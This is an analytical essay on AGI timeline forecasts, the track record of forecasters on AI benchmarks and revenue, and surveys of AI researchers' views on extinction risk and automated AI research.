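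Several calculations support the 2027 date. Simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors also ran their full model many times with varying assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That date moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May. This method calls for some caution because it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model, and something may be wrong with the model itself. The authors looked for reasons why it had failed but reached no firm conclusions, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

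### The safety leaders

A smaller survey falls between these extremes. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed people due to attend. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

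The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopt it. Those roles include a lot of physical work. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer jobs.

### Do the forecasters mean different things?

Forecasters' dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. An AI could be superb at AI research but unable to do a surgeon's or a judge's job, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, expect the first ability in 2027 and the second much later. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people date when they talk about timelines, including the first large physical effects of AI and the point at which human decisions stop mattering.

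But definitions can't explain the gap between LEAP and the rest, as forecasts from the first half of 2026 show.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, and most panelists agree that it does | About 2057 |
| Safety leaders | AI could fill over 90% of all roles, many of them physical | 2033 |
| Lifland | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 |

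(Lifland's date comes from a January median of 2035 and the shift of about a year and a half reported in April.)

Lifland's and the safety leaders' dates are more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's, even though Lifland's milestone is in most respects harder and the safety leaders' includes robots. The wait for panelists to agree might account for a few of those years. LEAP's three groups were also nine years apart on eight-hour software tasks, where they were all forecasting the same thing, so differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

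### Do they have different evidence?

The November forecasts drew on evidence that LEAP's panelists didn't have in spring, so some of the gap between 2027 and 2057 reflects the six months between the two sets of forecasts. Timing can't explain why the spring forecasts differed from each other. The time-horizon measurements were already public, but forecasters disagreed about whether the trend would continue. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April, a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes reaches eight hours in under six months. LEAP's median expert expected this to take until 2030.

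The AI Futures Project offers an even closer comparison, because its forecasters share a milestone, a model and most of their evidence. Much of their disagreement is about how far to trust the model. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent date was October 2070, and their co-author Brendan Halstead's was January 2050. Kokotajlo was more confident because the three methods agreed. Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

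### Does each group select its own answer?

The safety leaders may be a biased sample, and one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (about 0.25 in magnitude). It may be stronger among people in general, because few people who think the risk is negligible attend a meeting on existential risk.

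Selection explains less of the disagreement within LEAP. In its first three waves, the institute compared pairs of expert groups on each suitable question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 cases (7.8%), where chance alone would produce about 5%. Comparisons of small groups can miss moderate differences, but these results are weak evidence that a forecaster's profession determines the forecast, whether by making AI industry workers expect faster progress or economists more sceptical. Superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their record on geopolitical questions, gave slightly earlier AGI dates than the experts.

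Some people outside AI companies and the safety movement also have short timelines. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. The sample is too small to establish what the whole profession believes, but the respondents don't belong to the circle that attended the February summit.

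### Do insiders know something?

Company leaders have long given earlier dates than LEAP's experts. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. They see unreleased models but also have a product to promote. LEAP's comparison of professions can't separate these two influences on forecasts, because only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for the leading companies.

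METR's assessment is better evidence, since METR had inside access to Anthropic without sharing its commercial interest. But outsiders can't check most of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it did not remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's move to 2027 therefore depends largely on trust in METR's judgement.

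### Can AI speed up AI research?

Disagreement about recursive self-improvement has the largest effect on dates. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace of research. If AI doubles the pace once, AGI takes five years. If the pace instead doubles every year, to two, four and then eight times the old rate, AGI takes two and a half years. Someone who expects yearly doubling and someone who expects the old pace to return could agree about everything today's models can do and still give dates more than seven years apart.

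Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. AI improves through more computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

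By the same reasoning, the acceleration could stall if experiments matter more than Cotra assumes or good ideas become scarce more quickly, because even very large gains in researchers' speed would then add little to overall progress. METR saw no clear bottleneck of this kind, but a year of faster progress at one company doesn't rule out a later one. Mowshowitz, who thinks many forecasters should have shortened their timelines months before METR's report, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

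## Who foresaw how fast AI would progress?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2033 or 2050, but many of the same forecasters also predicted test scores, company revenue and mathematical results for 2025 and 2026. Most of them underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, and superforecasters usually did so by more than AI experts. Some company leaders overestimated the pace, as did *AI 2027* in places.

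### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The publication AI Digest invited people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped compare 421 people's forecasts with the results. Five of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring what AI systems can do.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
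|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
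| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(Where there are two starting scores, the second is from OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while people were still answering.)

The median forecasts were about right on most of the benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on cybersecurity. They were far too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, which rose only slightly during 2025.

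The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

The survey's outdated starting figure partly explains why respondents underestimated revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple, as the more optimistic respondents did, would have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

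Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue, so many respondents were too sure of their revenue forecasts.

These forecasters were not typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. This group had very short timelines and forecast benchmarks well for one year, but even they greatly underestimated how much people would pay for AI.

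### Experts and superforecasters

LEAP's experts did worse on FrontierMath, although they were forecasting later, in the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues reported that the experts' median forecast was a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and that only 23% of them expected 90% or more by then. AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, had forecast 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel.

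The experts also underestimated AI on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, apparently five years early.

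The comparison is imprecise because the benchmark's problems change over time, and a later set could be harder. The set also had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved only one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast was still too low, since the institute has said it will count the result as at least 33%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

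Their forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 also looks too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by 2025. Four of these were about AI, and on these both the superforecasters and the experts had thought what happened was unlikely.

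| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have forecast AI progress better because they understood AI better, but optimism about technology would also explain it, and would explain why experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. Across all 38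 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solving seven famous problems. Only one had been solved by August 2025, when LEAP began asking how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

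A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a solution with a computer-checkable proof. An unreleased model had proved that the equations describing how fluids move can break down in finite time. The company had tried the model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

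Other forecasters had been more sceptical than LEAP's experts. Todd cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which researchers' median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

None of this proves that 60% by 2040 was the wrong probability, or even that 10% by 2027 was. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and a single outcome can refute only a forecaster who was certain. But it can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. If Irma gave the event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and Jonah gave it 50%, the fact that it happened favours Jonah, because he thought it five times as likely. LEAP scores such forecasts by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Irma's penalty is 0.9 squared,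 or 0.81, and Jonah's is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. But if Irma also gave 10% to nine unrelated events and none of them happened, her ten forecasts together would look very good.

The question's rules complicate the scoring further. LEAP counts a problem as solved only if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If it doesn't comment before then, the 2027 deadline will pass and LEAP will score Irma's 10% as better than Jonah's 50%. Many of the more sceptical panelists cited this wait as a reason for low forecasts for 2027 and 2030. The experts' 10% therefore reflects doubts about both the institute's timing and AI's ability, and nobody can separate the two using the published median.

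The researchers' date of 2054 is harder to excuse, although it is also only the middle of a range.

### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Well-calibrated forecasters should err in both directions, but most errors in forecasting AI's abilities were underestimates. Ten low forecasts may still reflect a single mistake, because the same improvement in training can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together.

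Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. The first was often guessing halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, but it continued. The second was expecting progress to add percentage points to benchmark scores. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so the same progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% is more likely to raise it from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%.

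*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar experience. In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning it could complete software tasks of that length with 50% success. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 in case the trend had sped up. By early March, METR estimated that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR had too few long tasks for a precise estimate, and the margin of error ran from about 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the 24-hour forecast much too conservative.

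Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific tasks. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than Cotra had expected. It was furthest ahead in mathematics, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's mathematical olympiad. Cotra had given a 20% chance that an AI would organise a wedding for 100 guests by itself that year, but none was close to doing so. Cotra warned that tasks which are easy to specify in a forecast are easier than average for AI, so the list may exaggerate overall progress.

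Forecasts that simply extend a trend are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. An earlier tournament about AI progress mostly covered the period before GPT-4, and Metaculus's combined forecasts in it only narrowly beat chance, according to Open Philanthropy.

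### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

In January 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. His timing was nearly right, but the solution came from OpenAI, in September 2026, two months after that period ended. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about these problems. That forecast now looks much less accurate than Hassabis's. LEAP's panelists knew of both statements, and LEAP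 found that those who gave high probabilities tended to cite Hassabis.

Company leaders have also missed by wider margins. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard of prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four of them as missed, including three by company leaders.

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
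- Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce.

In the fourth prediction, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The only prediction that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

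This contradicts Todd less than it seems to. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true. The deadline for Amodei's six-month prediction passed in September 2025, but Todd's rule of thumb would extend it to September 2026. Altman's "may" was so cautious that hardly any outcome could have refuted it. The Ledger also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five are too few for a meaningful success rate. Todd's more favourable verdict also depends on a selection of statements.

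Musk's prediction is the clearest failure of the three because it was about general intelligence and had a firm date. The leaders' forecasts for human-level AI mostly range from 2026 to 2029, so most of them can't be judged yet.

*AI 2027* overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. It predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached that October. But it forecast that the largest AI company's revenue would be $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

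### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI dates?

The AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this would "naively" suggest HLMI is on track for about 2030.

The results don't support 2030 over later dates, because respondents who expected HLMI later were about as accurate. Epoch AI compared respondents who gave dates up to 2030 with those who gave later dates. The first group's accuracy scores averaged −0.014 and the second group's averaged 0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. That difference is small enough to be chance. Respondents with earlier dates predicted higher benchmark scores but were no more accurate overall.

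People can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland expected AGI in the early 2030s, for example, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI considers their different views of benchmarks a crucial part of this disagreement. Benchmark problems are usually well defined and give clear feedback, whereas a researcher's job may involve millions of lines of code and several unfinished projects at once. An AI could therefore master benchmarks long before it could do a researcher's job.

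However, Epoch AI's comparison can't show whether people who expect AGI in 2060 are worse at forecasting benchmarks, because nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040 and most of those with "late" dates meant the 2030s. LEAP's low forecasts leave it possible that they are. The 2022 tournament doesn't settle the question either, because its most accurate short-term forecasters were found to hold no distinctive views about existential risk, not about when AGI will arrive.

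Evidence from inside AI companies supports the sceptics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real work tasks that their models complete with 80% success. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At those ratios, a model credited with 40-hour tasks would manage real tasks of about an hour. This suggests that the benchmark forecasts are a poor guide to when AI could replace a company's researchers, though it doesn't show that they were wrong, because real tasks are messier than METR's.

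Customers, however, have paid for AI sooner than even the most optimistic survey respondents expected. The two findings are compatible if AI is worth a great deal to companies even when it can only do short pieces of work, but in that case revenue is also weak evidence about AGI.

A more direct test is a question from the 2022 tournament on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

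## How worried are AI researchers, and about what?

In autumn 2023, the median AI researcher gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The following summer, only 3% of researchers named this kind of danger in reply to an open question about what worried them most. The first figure comes from the AI Impacts survey. The second comes from a survey by University College London (UCL), which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

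| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | Everyone with a paper at six leading venues in 2022 | 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers on the arXiv website |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Respondents | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Main question on worry | How likely are these outcomes? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |

### The chance of something as bad as extinction

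AI Impacts asked all respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability between five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

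Nearly all respondents also answered one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. None of these questions was conditional on HLMI existing.

| Outcome | Respondents giving it at least a 10% chance | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 38% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 41% | 5% |
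| Extinction or similar from AI advances, at any time | 47% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar because humans can't control advanced AI | 51% | 10% |

The last row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so a gap of four percentage points could be chance, but the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

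Respondents' timelines shortened between 2022 and 2023, but their worry did not grow. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%.

### What researchers name first

The UCL team read 3,718 answers to its open question and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common was malicious use (10.6% of answers), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked much lower, at 3.4%, below hype about AI (5.1%).

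The ranking depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. There were separate categories for alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12.0%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. A single category of that size would have topped the list. But nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so combining those categories would produce an even larger one.

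Some worries about misuse may also have been about catastrophes. Karanam found that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind, so an answer about "bad actors" could refer to spam or to an engineered virus.

### How both results can be true

The two surveys measured different things, so a researcher could answer both honestly and be counted under different concerns. Suppose a speech recognition researcher is almost certain that fake recordings will disrupt elections and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. AI Impacts would count her among the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while UCL would classify her answer as concern about misinformation.

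AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern. The team asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals wasn't in the top five. Like AI Impacts' respondents, UCL's were optimistic overall: 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

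Taken literally, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of about 400 million lives, so anyone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put it far above fake recordings. Perhaps Kavita worries more about what is already happening than about something that might happen after 2047, or perhaps she had no particular probability in mind until she filled in the questionnaire. The second explanation is plausible for many respondents, since only 10.3% told AI Impacts they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

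O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their open question about respondents' main worry can't establish this, because the answers reveal little about what else respondents expect. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey didn't define AGI. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

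### Does asking about extinction suggest the answer?

Several researchers criticised the AI Impacts survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article that appeared in early 2024, soon after the results. Grace, who leads the survey, published a detailed defence of its methods in October 2025.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. One of his objections was that some of them required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes. That is a good reason to read the 38% figure as conditional on HLMI. But the assumption can't explain researchers' worry, because the three questions without it produced higher figures.

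Dietterich also argued that the survey is written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that its framing promotes the idea. Grace replied that half the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She added that the median was still 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed activists didn't produce the result, but it is a weak answer to Dietterich, because a leading question should most influence people who have thought least about the subject.

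Grace also discusses an experiment that supports the critics. Members of the public gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a number that small, since they could easily have written 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. These points are reasonable, but repeating the experiment with AI researchers would be much more convincing. Until then, the survey is better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than that they put it at 5% rather than 1%.

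Figures from other surveys also vary. Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

### Who took part, and what they had in mind

Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, although the invitation was vague about the subject. Grace points out that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. But even a modest difference in who started the survey could matter. If 18% of the researchers who saw at least a 5% risk had replied, compared with 13% of the others, the worried group would make up 58% of respondents but only half of the field. Any larger difference would put the field's true median below 5%, though a large minority would still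 see a serious risk.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people, who have less email to deal with, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the answers. Mitchell also complained that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This objection is stronger, because researchers who study discrimination or privacy might well have answered differently.

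Some critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, which comes partly from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that considers AI an existential threat. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. The funding may help explain why AI Impacts asked about extinction, but it is less likely to have affected the answers.

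Grace concedes most fully the criticism that the survey was vague. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace accepts that it is unclear what respondents were imagining. "Disempowerment" could mean a world in which everyone is alive but machines make all the important decisions, and some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity therefore overstated what the survey found.

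Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace largely agrees, and calls the figures rough estimates that should prompt more serious study. On this view, the figures are mainly useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which the survey does even if every individual estimate in it is poor.

Grace criticises the UCL survey too, partly for its response rate of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and they analysed only 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations. By the equivalent measure, 14% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted finished its survey. UCL's sample is larger, but AI Impacts did more to check whether its respondents were typical.

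### The worry about automated AI research

The 11 scenarios in the AI Impacts survey did not include AI taking over AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The researchers mostly feared that automated research would amplify all the other risks, a concern raised in 18 of the interviews. If AI systems are learning to break into computer networks, for example, faster research brings that ability sooner and leaves less time to repair the networks. In 17 interviews, the researcher feared that regulators and institutions would fall behind. Six people worried that whoever automated research first could gain a lead that nobody else could close.

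That 20 out of 25 held this view doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion". Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, including from an AI safety training programme. The team also looked for people who disagreed, but people who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be included. In the UCL survey, which didn't prompt respondents, only 1.6% named the speed of AI development as their main worry.

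The interviews are more useful for showing why researchers disagree. Staff at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. One PhD student argued that current language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because even human experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Yet only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

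Company researchers said they had watched sceptical arguments fail one after another, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism after decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Self-selection and commercial incentives may also contribute, and may affect company leaders' forecasts too, but 25 interviews are too few to establish how much each factor matters.

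The wider field was undecided in 2023, when AI Impacts asked how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median answer was "even chance". The academics' doubts of 2025 may have weakened since. Conitzer wrote in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement had been an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that AI's abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it "seem plausible".

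Concern inside the companies became more public during 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by company employees, focused on automated research. Field (2026) wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at the top companies worried more about automating their own job than any other. In September, Olson (2026) reported a similar warning from AI pioneers in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

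### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

Specialists in AI risk worry about both everyday and extreme harms. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) announced a study of 272 of them, which the university ran with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT Sloan, they judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, and their concerns ranged from sophisticated false information to bioweapons and self-improving AI. The study recruited people who assess AI risk, so it can't show how worried other researchers are.

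The LEAP panel covers a broader group. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered separately under two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

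| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute calls this a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt, a fear that was also common in the interviews. The two groups disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe on this scale.

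These figures can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%. LEAP's definition of catastrophe requires deaths but could leave 90% of people alive, whereas AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment. The 0.08% is relevant to the dispute about tiny probabilities because it shows that experts will give a fraction of 1% when they think an outcome is that unlikely. The same experts still gave 10% for the rapid scenario by 2100.

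The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, including war and disease. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share of the risk was about 30%.

Experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The public was less hopeful than either group about AI's overall effect on the United States, so its lower figure doesn't mean it is less worried about AI in general.

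Experts in this wave also forecast harms similar to the misuse that UCL's respondents feared. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

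Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

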